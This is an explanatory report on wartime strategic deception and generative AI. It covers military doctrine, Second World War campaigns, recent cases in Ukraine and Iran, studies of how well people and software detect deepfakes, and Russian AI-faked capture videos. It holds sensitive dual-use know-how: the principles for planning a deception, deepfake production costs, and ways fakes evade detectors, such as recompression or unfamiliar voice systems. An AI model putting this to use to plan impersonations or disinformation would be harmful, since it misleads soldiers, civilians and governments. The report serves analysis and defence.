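# Generative AI and Strategic Deception in Wartime: Faked Leaders, Rebuttals and Authentication

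## What strategic deception is, and what a faked leader's message adds

Strategic deception means deliberately misleading an enemy's leaders into decisions that help the deceiver. Armies have practised it since antiquity, usually with objects and planted information, such as dummy tanks, false radio traffic, double agents or, in Britain's Operation Mincemeat of 1943, a corpse carrying false official letters. Generative AI (software that learns from very large collections of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video) gives deceivers another tool because it can imitate a particular person. In March 2022, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky calling on Ukrainians to surrender appeared on a Ukrainian news site. This was the first high-profile use of such a fake in an armed conflict, according to *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023).

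A faked leader message is a fabricated order or statement that its maker presents as coming from a real political or military leader. Forgers produced such messages long before computers existed. Military planners have worked out in some detail what a deception must accomplish to succeed, which helps in judging what AI adds to these forgeries.

### What counts as deception

American doctrine uses the term "military deception". The U.S. Marine Corps' current manual, *Deception* (2024), defines it as actions that deliberately mislead enemy decision-makers and so cause them to do something, or fail to do something, that helps the deceiver's mission. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, a 2017 manual for all the American services, states that a false belief is not enough: "Target must act, not just think."

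Not everyone requires the target to act on the false belief. The definitions from scholars and armed forces collected in *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) differ on this point. The scholars Roy Godson and James Wirtz require only that an adversary come to believe something untrue. The historian Charles Cruickshank requires that the enemy do something, or not do something, that weakens his position, and under NATO doctrine the resulting behaviour must likewise suit the commander. If a million people believed a fake video of a leader but none of them did anything differently, Godson and Wirtz could call the deception successful, while an American planner would have to call it a failure. The American and NATO standard is more useful in war, but much harder to check, since people rarely announce why they acted.

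The word "strategic" refers to the level of the decision. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) distinguishes deception that supports campaigns and major operations, which large joint headquarters plan, from tactical deception, which helps a local commander gain a local advantage. The Army adds that the levels of war have no fixed boundaries, and the Joint Chiefs warn that a tactical deception can have strategic implications. A false order to one brigade is normally tactical, for example, but it can have strategic effects if that brigade is holding the road to the capital.

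### From what the target sees to what it does

The target of a deception is the person or group whose decision the deceiver wants to change. In American doctrine, the target is normally a single enemy decision-maker with the authority to give the order the deceiver wants. The channel, which the manuals call a conduit, is the route by which a message reaches the target, such as a spy, a radio net, a phone line, a satellite picture or a news site.

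In a deception, the target sees something, draws a conclusion and acts on it. Planners work through this "see, think, do" sequence backwards. The U.S. Marine Corps gives the example of an attack on a defended line, in which the attacker wants the enemy's reserve to stay where it is for three days (the "do"). The planners first identify who controls the reserve, an imaginary Colonel Doe. To leave it in place, he must think that nothing immediately threatens his main effort, and to think that, he must see no forces massing near the line. The planners therefore need to camouflage the tanks that stand ready there.

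Each link can fail separately. The colonel's scouts may never look at the right spot, or they may see the false sign and not believe it, or the colonel may believe it and still move the reserve for some other reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore measure whether the false sign reached the target and whether it then moved his perceptions and actions in the desired direction. Much public discussion of fake videos stops at the first measurement. View counts show how many people saw a fake, but not what they concluded or did.

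The Joint Chiefs call a channel simple if it delivers information directly to the decision-maker, and complex if the information passes through filters, such as analysts or staff officers, who may alter it, add context or slow it down. Most deception of a high command has to pass through complex channels. This takes time, which planners have to allow for, but it also helps the deception, because the target's own staff assemble the false picture from scattered pieces. The U.S. Army notes that people tend to trust information they have worked for more than information they are given.

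A phone call in a superior's voice is a simple channel that can, within seconds, reach the person who must act, with no analyst examining it on the way. But it also supplies a ready-made conclusion, and the Army's planners expect a careful enemy to distrust information that comes so easily. A faked leader message is therefore faster than the classic deception campaigns, but it lacks the conviction they built by letting their targets slowly piece together the conclusion themselves.

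### Hiding the true and showing the false

Every deception combines dissimulation, which hides what is true, with simulation, which shows what is false. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) uses both terms. Camouflaging real tanks is dissimulation, and building dummy tanks somewhere else is simulation. The U.S. Marine Corps treats the two as complementary and expects a deception story to contain some truth. The Joint Chiefs recommend a very high proportion of true signs to false ones, because a story made mainly of real activity is easier to believe and harder to disprove.

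They also warn about "competing observables", meaning anything the target can see that contradicts the story. A dummy army fails if a reconnaissance aircraft photographs the real one. Planners hide such contradictions, work them into the story or knock out the channel that would reveal them.

A faked leader's message is almost pure simulation, meaning that it shows something false but hides little of what is real. The strongest evidence against it is the real leader, who is usually alive and can deny it on television or through a press office. The leader will contradict the message sooner or later unless the deceiver can cut their communications or picks a recipient who will act before hearing from anyone else.

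### Certainty and confusion

Deceptions also differ in the state of mind they aim to produce. Misleading deception makes the target confident in one false belief. American manuals call it "ambiguity-decreasing", and the Joint Chiefs describe its victim as "very certain and very wrong". Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure what to believe, so that it delays, freezes or spreads its forces over too many places. The Joint Chiefs' example of combining the two is the cover plan for the 1944 Normandy landings, which maintained several threats to Europe's edges while fixing German attention in France on the wrong stretch of coast.

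Sources differ somewhat on whether it is better to mislead an enemy or to increase ambiguity. Ryan and Singer reproduce ten maxims from a 1981 CIA research project, one of which is that planners should, where possible, make the victim more certain of a particular falsehood rather than just less certain of the truth. The U.S. Army says misleading deception is harder to plan because it takes detailed knowledge of what the enemy already believes and how the enemy's intelligence system works. It recommends misleading deception against strong-minded commanders who accept risk, and ambiguity against indecisive ones who avoid it.

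A faked leader's message can either mislead or increase ambiguity. A convincing fake order to withdraw, sent to one officer, is misleading deception. A series of fakes that nobody quite believes may still increase ambiguity, because soldiers and civilians whose superiors have warned them to distrust messages from the top may ignore a genuine one. Byman and colleagues call this a mirror image of the false order, since people discard a real instruction instead of following a fake one. A fake may therefore still work after it is exposed, but the deceiver has to settle for confusion, which is much harder to steer toward a particular result.

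### Whose decision is meant to change

Strategic deception shares tools with propaganda and psychological operations, but they are easiest to tell apart by whom they try to influence. Strategic deception tries to change the decision of an enemy leader or commander. Propaganda tries to win a broad audience's support or sap its will, using true or false material. Psychological operations, which the American armed forces call military information support operations, try to influence the emotions, motives and behaviour of chosen foreign audiences, such as enemy conscripts or the people of an occupied town. The U.S. Marine Corps says that no law or policy requires these operations to be truthful, but that they generally are, because an audience that catches the sender lying will not believe the next leaflet.

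Disinformation is false information spread on purpose, often without aiming to influence a particular decision. Byman and colleagues cite the Soviet KGB's story that the American government had invented the AIDS virus, which damaged the government's reputation but was not aimed at a specific military decision.

The American armed forces build this distinction into their rules. Under the Marine manual, planners need further legal review before deliberately directing deception at anyone outside the enemy's military decision-making, and they may never mislead the American public, Congress or news media. Ordinary usage is looser. Ryan and Singer, for instance, use "strategic deception" for AI-made disinformation aimed at whole populations. The narrower sense is worth keeping because a fake aimed at a general and one aimed at a nation work under different conditions and call for different countermeasures.

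### Deepfakes and voice clones

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The word comes from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. The method that Byman and colleagues described in 2023 uses two such networks. One generates images, at first little better than noise, and the other compares them with real images to identify the fakes. Each time the second network identifies a fake, the generator adjusts, and the process repeats until neither network improves. Many newer systems instead use diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise from an image step by step until a clear picture is left.

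Either method can turn a person's likeness into a kind of puppet. Researchers at Northwestern University demonstrated this by making Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead Islamic State spokesman, appear to deliver words that the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad had spoken in a real video.

A voice clone is AI-generated speech that imitates a particular person's voice. It suits telephones and radios, where listeners expect no picture and orders are often given. Generative AI can also imitate a leader's writing style. Text is the oldest form of faked leader message and needs the least technology, since a forger with access to an official website or account only has to type a few sentences.

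### Why a leader's words are different

Most deceptions are about facts, such as where the tanks are or when the attack will come. A leader's words can be evidence about facts, but they also create them. If a president really orders a ceasefire, the order exists, and a soldier who receives it doesn't need to work out whether it fits the military situation. The forger therefore has to fake only the speaker's identity, whereas inventing an army takes hundreds of consistent signs. For the same reason, a single successful check on the speaker's identity is enough to defeat the forgery.

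A faked leader's message also has a different target from the classic campaigns. Instead of trying to fool a leader, the deceiver impersonates one to fool the people who listen to leaders. These people fall into three groups.

Subordinates may obey a faked leader's message because they take a leader's words as orders. An army depends on training its members to obey recognised superiors promptly, and the forger exploits that training. The idea is an old one, and a U.S. Marine Corps manual lists false orders in the enemy commander's name among typically permissible ruses, along with false radio and telephone messages and the use of the enemy's passwords. Such ruses must not become perfidy, which the manual defines as abusing an enemy's trust in a protection given by the law of war in order to kill or wound. Deceiving subordinates is the case closest to strategic deception proper, because the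 recipient may have the authority to make the decision the deceiver needs.

A faked message from a leader may demoralize the public. Civilians seldom receive orders from a president, but they look to one for signs that the war is worth fighting and that someone is still in charge. Byman and colleagues describe hypothetical fakes in which leaders laugh at the dead, insult their own soldiers or call the war lost. Such a video would affect the battlefield indirectly, through many people's decisions about whether to enlist and whether to flee. It has more in common with a psychological operation than with a false order.

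Foreign governments may react to a faked leader's message because they treat a leader's words as commitments, such as threats, promises or offers of terms. In 2017 several Gulf states began a confrontation with Qatar after hackers spread fake quotations from its emir, which they could do without AI. Byman and colleagues discuss the episode alongside historical pretexts for war, which suggests some caution about whether the fake caused the confrontation, since a government that already wants a quarrel may use a fake without believing it.

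A leader's public appearance can matter as much as the message because it shows that the state still functions. In Gabon, the president gave a stiff, expressionless address that some people suspected was a deepfake. His critics questioned his fitness to rule, and the military attempted a coup. Byman and colleagues leave open whether the video was fake; the president may simply have been ill. Uncertainty about who was governing may have been enough to prompt these reactions.

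According to the Marine manual, a deception has to be plausible only for the limited period in which the deceiver can benefit from it. This applies to all three groups. A false order to open a gate may need to be believed for only ten minutes, while a false surrender would have to be believed for days, even though the real president was free to speak. The evidence therefore has to help answer when faked leader messages change what people do and when people merely watch them, how fast a rebuttal works compared with how fast the recipients act, and what governments and armed forces should prepare before the first fake arrives.

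## How past deception campaigns worked

The Second World War offers unusually good evidence on whether deception changed an enemy's decisions, because British codebreakers were reading German messages during Britain's deception campaigns and historians later had German records as well. Much of what planners now believe about deception comes from two of these campaigns, Operation Mincemeat in 1943 and Operation Fortitude in 1944.

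### Operation Mincemeat

In January 1943 the Allies chose Sicily as their next objective after North Africa, a target so obvious that they expected the Germans to guess it. They also knew Hitler feared an invasion of the Balkans, which supplied Germany with copper, bauxite, chrome and oil. Their cover plan, Operation Barclay, exploited that fear. In Cairo they set up a headquarters for a twelve-division army that did not exist, recruited Greek interpreters and stockpiled Greek maps. Operation Mincemeat added a document that seemed to confirm the story.

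Ewen Montagu, a naval intelligence officer, and Charles Cholmondeley, who worked for the security service MI5, proposed to float a corpse ashore in Spain with false papers on it. Spain was officially neutral, but its government cooperated with the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service. After an air crash off Cádiz in September 1942, the Spanish had returned a British courier's body with a secret letter still unopened. The Germans had copied a notebook belonging to a French agent who died in the same crash, but dismissed it as disinformation. Montagu and Cholmondeley therefore needed someone to open their letter, and needed its readers to trust the man who carried it.

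The letter was from Lieutenant General Sir Archibald Nye, vice chief of the Imperial General Staff, to General Sir Harold Alexander, an army group commander in North Africa. Nye told Alexander that the Germans had been strengthening their defenses in Greece and Crete, and that the chiefs of staff were therefore reinforcing two planned assaults on the Greek coast, at Cape Araxos and Kalamata. He named Sicily as a cover target so that the Germans might dismiss an accurate leak about Sicily as part of the deception. The planners' own drafts had sounded unnatural, so Nye wrote the letter himself and included some grumbling about American medals.

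The courier was the body of Glyndwr Michael, a homeless man who had died from eating rat poison. Montagu and Cholmondeley gave him the identity of Major William Martin of the Royal Marines, along with a photograph of a fiancée, love letters, a receipt for a ring, theatre ticket stubs and a letter from his bank demanding payment of an overdraft. Montagu spent weeks rubbing the identity cards on his trousers to age them. The planners also put a single eyelash in the letter so they could tell later whether anyone had opened it.

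A submarine released the body off Huelva on 30 April. British diplomats then exchanged anxious cables about the missing briefcase in a cipher they knew the Germans had broken. Spanish officials eased the letter out of its sealed envelope, photographed it and passed the contents to the Germans on 8 May. When the papers came back to London, the eyelash was gone, and the letter curled as it dried into the roll the Spanish had wound it into.

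On 14 May the British decrypted a German message warning of an invasion in the Balkans. The same day, Admiral Karl Dönitz met Hitler and recorded that Hitler disagreed with Mussolini, who thought Sicily was the most likely target. Hitler believed the captured letter confirmed his assumption that the attack would fall mainly on Sardinia and the Peloponnese. He ordered the 1st Panzer Division from France to Greece. By the end of June the Germans had doubled their strength on Sardinia to 10,000 men and moved torpedo boats from Sicily to the Greek islands. Barton Whaley, an American scholar who compiled a large study of military deception in the 1960s, counted 7 German divisions in the Balkans in early May and 13 on 10 July. Other accounts give 18 by the end of June. Four hours after the landings on Sicily began, 21 German aircraft still left the island to reinforce Sardinia.

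Sicily fell in 38 days instead of the forecast 90, and the Allies lost 12 ships when the navy had expected to lose 300. It is less clear how much the letter contributed. The historian Jon Latimer points out that Hitler distrusted the Italians and did not want to risk German troops beside them. Michael Howard called Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war, but thought it mattered less to the campaign than Hitler's "congenital obsession with the Balkans". Dönitz's note fits Howard's view, since Hitler treated the letter as confirmation of what he already thought.

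### Operation Fortitude

The invasion of France in 1944 was harder because the Allies had 37 divisions to land against about 60 German ones, and the deception had to keep working after the troops were ashore. The southern half of Operation Fortitude aimed to convince the German high command that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come later at the Pas-de-Calais, where the sea crossing was shortest. The northern half simulated a threat to Norway from Scotland.

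The first deception plan mostly tried to hide the real invasion plan. Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for General Montgomery, thought this useless. He argued that the Germans might well notice that the Allies were ready in early June, and would then have weeks to crush a landing in Normandy before turning back to Calais. In his view, they had to fear a second attack enough to leave troops at Calais. He tore up a copy of the deception plan at a February meeting and then rewrote the plan.

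His version centred on the First United States Army Group, an administrative headquarters that the Germans already knew about from radio intercepts. The Allies filled it with real and invented formations and put George Patton in command, because the Germans rated him highly. They passed the story on mainly through double agents, German spies whom the British had captured or recruited. The most trusted was Juan Pujol García, codenamed Garbo, who claimed to run 27 sub-agents across Britain, all of them imaginary. The agents reported shoulder badges and vehicle markings, from which German intelligence officers worked out the shape of the army. They rarely reported plans, which would have looked suspicious. Reports from south-central England were largely true, while those from the south-east described mostly fictional units.

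The Allies used dummy equipment and fake radio traffic, but these probably mattered less than popular accounts suggest. The Germans could hardly fly reconnaissance over England by then, and Strangeways refused to spend effort on most of the physical display. The dummy landing craft, made of wood and canvas, were so light that wind and rain flipped many of them over. The Germans were probably not listening to the fake radio traffic. Roger Hesketh, who served on the Allied deception staff, later found no evidence that radio or visual deception had contributed anything.

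The Allies could check whether the Germans believed the story. On 1 June they decrypted a report by Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, on a recent conversation with Hitler. Hitler expected diversionary attacks in several places, including Norway and part of western France, followed by an attack in force across the Strait of Dover, which closely matched the Allies' story.

After the landings, the Allies exploited the Germans' trust in Garbo. On 9 June he told his German controllers that Patton's army group had not moved and that Normandy was a trap to draw off German reserves. The next day the Germans halted the transfer of an SS armoured division to Normandy, though historians disagree about how much Garbo's message influenced this. Most of the German Fifteenth Army, which guarded the Calais coast, stayed there for roughly seven weeks after D-Day.

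The deceivers had to keep changing their story as events contradicted it. When Patton appeared in Normandy, they spread a rumour that he had lost his command for refusing to give units to Montgomery. They formally ended Fortitude on 28 September. The northern plan seems to have achieved less. By Whaley's figures, the Germans had 16 divisions in Norway and Denmark in January 1944 and 18 on D-Day, so at most the threat from Scotland kept troops there whom Hitler might otherwise have sent to France.

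### The principles planners drew

A CIA research project compiled the ten maxims that Ryan and Singer reprint and published them in 1981 as *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*. Four ideas in the collection explain most of what happened in 1943 and 1944.

Magruder's principle, named after a Confederate general, is that it is easier to strengthen what a target already believes than to change it. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, explained it with experiments on perception. Intelligence analysts first see a problem when the evidence is unclear, and the vaguer the evidence, the more their expectations shape what they see. Later information arrives in small pieces, none strong enough on its own to overturn the first impression. Analysts who have put a judgment in writing also have a stake in defending it. The British once tried to make the Germans distrust one of Britain's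 own double agents so that the others would look better, but the Germans went on trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

*Second World War Deception*, a US Air Force study, urged American planners to put more stress on exploiting beliefs that an adversary already holds. Such deceptions are the most likely to work, but the deceiver can also be least sure that they made a difference, because the target was already inclined to believe them.

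Jones's dilemma, named after R. V. Jones, who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Ministry, is that deception gets harder as the target gains more sources of information, but likelier to succeed the more of those sources the deceiver controls. Jones acted on this before D-Day, insisting that the Allies attack two radar stations elsewhere for every one they attacked in the invasion area, so that the bombing would not reveal where they planned to land. Conditions in 1944 were unusually favorable for deception, because Germany had almost no aerial reconnaissance over England and the British controlled all of its spies there. Heuer adds that control also helps for a psychological reason, since people are more confident in a little evidence that all agrees than in a larger body with some contradictions. He also thought that planners worry too much about leaks, because a target that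 has made up its mind can explain away a good deal.

The third idea is feedback. A deceiver who cannot see the target's reaction does not know whether to continue, change the story or stop. Feedback matters all the more because, as Heuer points out, planners who have discussed a message for months tend to overestimate how clear it will be to someone seeing it for the first time. Ultra, the British programme that decrypted German signals, let the planners of 1943 and 1944 correct for this, but few other planners have had anything comparable.

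Finally, a deceiver should save a trusted channel for when it matters most. The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that it can be worth keeping such a channel idle, or feeding it the truth, despite the sacrifice involved and the risk of never using it to deceive. Garbo is the obvious example. Davis and Grabo, two American intelligence officials whose job was to warn of attacks, applied the same reasoning to governments in a 1972 paper. They argued that the Soviet Union could not lie constantly to an American president and still be believed, and that its denials about missiles in Cuba in 1962 carried some weight because it rarely lied to one. In 1968 Moscow announced military exercises in Eastern Europe as cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia. Many American analysts accepted the announcements because every earlier one they could remember had been accurate. Some still described the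 exercises as real after the invasion.

An official statement can be a trusted channel, just as a spy can. Someone who fakes a leader's message relies on trust that the real leader built up, whereas the British had to build trust in Garbo through years of mostly accurate reports.

### How often deception works

The strongest numerical evidence that deception works comes from Whaley's study *Stratagem*, which covers 168 battles in 17 wars between 1914 and 1968. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* summarised the results. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of the strategic surprises and 57% of the tactical ones. Secrecy alone explained very few. The average casualty ratio favoured the attacker by 15 to 1 with surprise and by 1.7 to 1 without it. Attackers lost one of 50 battles in which they achieved intense surprise and 30 of 50 fought without surprise. Whaley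 concluded that planning a deception made surprise eight times more likely.

The counts behind the 82% and the 57% look like this:

| | Surprise and deception | Surprise only | Deception only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic operations | 49 | 11 | 7 | not in the table |
| Tactical operations | 25 | 19 | 3 | not in the table |

Deception led to surprise in 49 of the 56 strategic operations that used it, or 88%. Judging how much deception helped requires knowing how often attacks without it achieved surprise, which can't be calculated from Whaley's table. He listed only strategic operations that involved surprise, deception or both, so attacks with neither are missing. If there were 11 such attacks, half of all attacks without deception achieved surprise; if there were 200, only about 5% did. Whaley was aware of the gap and wrote that one would need the total number of battles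 in each war to work out the true proportions.

The seven failed strategic deceptions are probably an undercount too. Heuer warned that successful deceptions are memorable and attract more historians than operations without deception. A failed deception may leave little trace if the target never noticed it and the deceiver had no reason to publicise it. Attackers able to organise an elaborate deception were also probably better staffed and better informed than average, which would have helped them win even without it.

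Mincemeat and Fortitude are persuasive evidence that deception can work, even without statistics, because the records show that German leaders repeated the planted stories and moved or held troops to match them. But the data do not show that deception usually works. A safer reading is that it often works when it confirms what the target already suspects and the deceiver controls most of what the target can see.

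### Deception under constant surveillance

Whaley also thought that surprise without deception was becoming rarer, because intelligence analysis was improving much faster than the means of hiding from it. Drones and commercial satellites have since greatly strengthened that trend. By Jones's reasoning, deception should now be harder too, because no modern deceiver controls the enemy's sources as the British did in 1944.

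In Ukraine, both sides watch the front from the air almost continuously, and deception has survived there partly by using real operations as cover. Through the summer of 2022, Ukrainian officials talked openly about retaking Kherson, in the south, and Russia moved some of its better units there. Ukraine did attack toward Kherson at the end of August. On 6 September it also struck in the Kharkiv region, where the Russian line was thin, and within days it had retaken the town of Izium. A Ukrainian special forces spokesman afterwards called the Kherson talk a disinformation operation, although the southern offensive was real and Ukraine recovered the city of Kherson in November. Whaley, following the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, had described plans with alternative objectives, in which the attacker threatens two places worth taking and the defender cannot cover both. Satellite pictures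 do not help the defender much against such a plan, because both threats are real.

Russia's troop movements are the kind of visible evidence that most modern cases lack, but they do not establish why Russia moved the troops. Kherson was the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion, and its garrison depended on bridges across the Dnipro that Ukraine was hitting with rockets. Moscow had reasons to reinforce it regardless of what Kyiv said, just as Hitler had reasons to reinforce Greece.

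Deception can also work through surveillance. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden replicas of its American rocket launchers, which look like valuable targets to a drone operator who has only a few seconds of video to judge by. Ukrainian officials said the replicas had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The method is sound on Jones's terms because a drone feed is one more channel, and when the Russians relied on that feed alone to fire, Ukraine didn't need to control any others.

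Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 relied much more on secrecy, and many of the soldiers learned their objective only shortly before they crossed the border. According to press accounts, Russian commanders had reports of a build-up and discounted them. If so, surveillance detected the build-up but didn't change the commanders' preconceptions, much as Heuer would have predicted.

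Diplomacy appears to have provided cover for Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June for a sixth round of nuclear talks. President Trump said publicly that he did not want Israel to attack while a deal was possible. Israel struck early on 13 June and killed several of Iran's most senior commanders, some of them at home. Israeli officials then told reporters that Trump's public opposition had been a pretence, meant to persuade Iran that no attack was imminent and keep the targets from moving.

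Iranian officials told reporters that they had not expected an attack before the talks, had treated warnings of one as pressure to extract concessions, and had not moved senior officers to shelter. They held this view even though Washington had publicly begun withdrawing staff from its Baghdad embassy two days before the attack. Another ruse, a fake summons to Iranian commanders, may also have contributed to the losses.

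It remains uncertain how much of the diplomacy, if any, was deception. The talks had run for two months, and Trump may have wanted a deal until quite late. Heuer noted that people tend to see a coherent plan behind other governments' behaviour, when accident, bargaining or a change of mind would explain it equally well. A government whose strike has just succeeded benefits from this bias, because a muddled policy looks better afterwards as a ruse. The effect on Iran's commanders was the same either way, but planners who want to repeat the method would need to know whether the deception was intended. Talks would also be less useful as cover, since Iran has reason to discount the next scheduled round.

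The evidence is weakest for the false story the CIA spread in April 2026 during the search for a downed American airman. All public information about the story's effect comes from the American side, which had an obvious interest in presenting it as a success. No equivalent of the Ōshima decrypt or Dönitz's note has appeared. Better evidence would be an enemy order sending search parties to the wrong place, or testimony from someone who received one. The story may have diverted the searchers, but they may instead have lost time to difficult ground and poor coordination, or never heard it.

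## What generative AI makes easier and what it does not

The planners of Mincemeat and Fortitude had to produce a convincing message, get it to the right person, keep other evidence from contradicting it and find out whether it had worked. Generative AI makes the message far easier to produce, but it helps much less with the other three tasks.

### The tasks of a deception campaign

AI has made the most difference to faking a person's likeness. The Mincemeat planners could ask General Nye to write his own letter, but a deceiver impersonating an enemy general has no such help and once needed a skilled mimic or forger. In 2023 Byman and colleagues estimated that making a convincing video of a particular person took several hours of computing on equipment that might cost no more than $10,000. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used freely available software to make five-second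 clips of people speaking, each taking 3 to 33 minutes on one specialised processor.

Generative AI also lets deceivers produce pictures in very large quantities without a photographer, a staged scene or good light, as Meier (2025) points out in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence procurement agency. They also no longer have to recycle old pictures, which anyone can trace with an image search. But large quantities suit ambiguity-increasing deception better than misleading deception. Garbo's many small reports worked because they all pointed to the same imaginary army, whereas hundreds of fakes made by different people support conflicting stories.

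Generative AI makes only part of tailoring a deception to its target easier. It can write in any language and imitate a superior's style, and an American counter-intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* said that fake identities can now fool the people who know the real person best. But a deceiver also has to know what the target expects and fears, as the British knew that Hitler worried about the Balkans, and that knowledge comes from intelligence work.

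Generative AI has made fakes faster to produce for much the same reason that it has improved their likeness. When Patton turned up in Normandy, the Allies needed a new story to explain his presence. A deceiver in that position today could have a video supporting the new story within an hour. This speed matters most for deceptions that only have to last a short time.

How hard it is to get access to a channel depends on the target. A deceiver can easily reach the public through social media, but not a brigade commander's radio net. In December 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broadcast a newscast with an AI-generated presenter to viewers in the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Canada. Creating the presenter was easier than getting the newscast on air, which required hijacking streaming services. AI may make break-ins easier as well. Jackson, Richardson and colleagues (2024),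 in *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence Generated Content*, a student project at the US Army War College, expect it to increase the speed and sophistication of attacks on computer networks.

AI helps least with making a fake consistent with the target's other evidence. A deceiver can generate supporting pictures but cannot generate what the target's own drones and scouts report, so Jones's dilemma still applies: deception gets harder as the target gains sources the deceiver doesn't control. It is also as hard as before to find out whether the target believes the fake, since AI does not provide the kind of feedback the Allies got from Ultra, their decrypts of German messages in the Second World War.

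### How well people detect fakes

In studies published in 2026, three teams tested whether people can tell AI-made material from real material. Shykula and colleagues showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking. Liang, Ma and colleagues, in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, asked 20 reviewers to judge footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Müller and Choong, in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments about English speech from 138 voice systems and from real speakers.

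| Test | Judges | Fakes caught | Genuine clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues, people speaking | about 118 | 52.6% | 76.0% |
| The same test, hardest video generator | about 118 | 25.2% | 76.0% |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis footage | 20 | 60.3% | 71.9% |
| The same test, hardest video generator | 20 | 40.7% | 71.9% |
| Müller and Choong, speech | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
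| The same test, commercial voice systems | 1,768 | 61.3% | 64.1% |

Viewers caught 25.2% of the clips from the generator in the second row. They took the other 74.8% for real, almost the same as the 76.0% of genuine clips they accepted, so they could not tell the two apart. The same volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other collections. Most of those fakes altered a face or lip movements in existing footage, so the newer generators probably explain the lower rate.

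People also mistake real material for fakes. Liang's reviewers labelled 22.8% of the genuine crisis footage as generated. Müller and Choong compared their results with a 2021 round of the same game. Players caught about as many fakes as before (72.9% in 2021) but recognised only 64.1% of genuine speech, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing suspicion of all recordings. Some of the fall may be due to how the test was run, since players volunteered and the later round used a much wider mix of voice systems.

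Recognising a particular person is a different task from telling a person from a machine, and an impostor on the phone mostly needs to be taken for a particular person. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners in a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues took a cloned voice and the real one for the same person about 80% of the time, but were right about whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Audio alone may also be easier to fake, since fakes that combine video, audio and text appear easier to detect than audio or text alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

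People find a video less credible when it looks wrong, but this protection weakens as the visible flaws disappear. In three 2023 experiments reported in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026), 333, 355 and 365 Americans watched versions of an educational video about viruses. They found the message less credible when the picture was distorted or when the presenter's face or voice was a somewhat crude deepfake, but they still learned about as much from it.

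All these tests measure what people can learn from sight or sound alone, and they leave out things that matter in war. The judges knew that some clips were fake, while a tired officer may not consider that possibility. But the judges also saw or heard strangers and had no surrounding events to check the clips against, whereas a Ukrainian soldier knows how Zelensky talks and what he said yesterday.

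### How well software detects fakes

Researchers usually score detection software by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. Shykula and colleagues used a new collection to test nine detectors that earlier teams had trained on older face-manipulation videos. The best scored 69.7%. Another, which had scored 94.3% on an older collection, scored 49.8%.

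Retraining a detector can help, but the results are unpredictable. After the team retrained the best detector on clips from one freely available generator, it scored at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators. Retraining it on a different generator's clips lowered its average score. Detectors also often pick up traces that people cannot see. The generator whose clips fooled viewers most was among the easier ones for several detectors.

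Political footage gives similar results. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips. Existing detectors scored between 44.8% and 78.1%, and flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of the real clips as fake at settings meant to limit false alarms to 5%. The team's own detector scored 94.1%. Uploaders can also alter a clip slightly so that a detector mistakes a fake for real footage, or real footage for a fake.

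Ordinary circulation makes fakes harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues applied the kind of processing that happens on social media, the share of fakes caught by one family of detectors fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Detectors also perform poorly on material from actual platforms. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), in an earlier test on fakes shared in 2024, freely available detectors lost roughly half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

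Software is better than people at detecting fake voices. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time, more than 20 points better than the players, although it fell to about 84% on two of the newer types of voice system. They caution that such detectors often fail on voice systems that are new to them, which gives an enemy preparing an important impersonation good reason to use one.

### Russia's faked captures

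Russian forces have used AI to fake battlefield success. In September 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington research group that maps the front, reported that Russian sources were using AI-generated videos to claim Ukrainian territory they had not taken (Bern, 2026, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*). By November ISW had identified 35 clips that AI had probably generated or altered, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026).

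One clip circulated by the Russian defence ministry appeared to show a soldier waving a Russian flag from a ruined building in Dobropillya, a town in the Donetsk region. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, which investigates the war from public sources, noticed that the flag jumps and then seems to be attached to the pole by its opposite edge. Putin announced the capture of the town in October, but nearly three weeks later Ukrainian troops still held their lines there. In another clip, from July, a soldier outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz looks too large for the scene and then vanishes. A week later the ministry said it had captured the village, while the Ukrainian General Staff said the Russians were 10 kilometres away.

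Ukrainian officers say Russian infantry also slip into villages in pairs to film themselves with a flag before the defenders kill them. A generated clip provides the same "proof" without sending anyone, which helps explain why AI appealed to these units.

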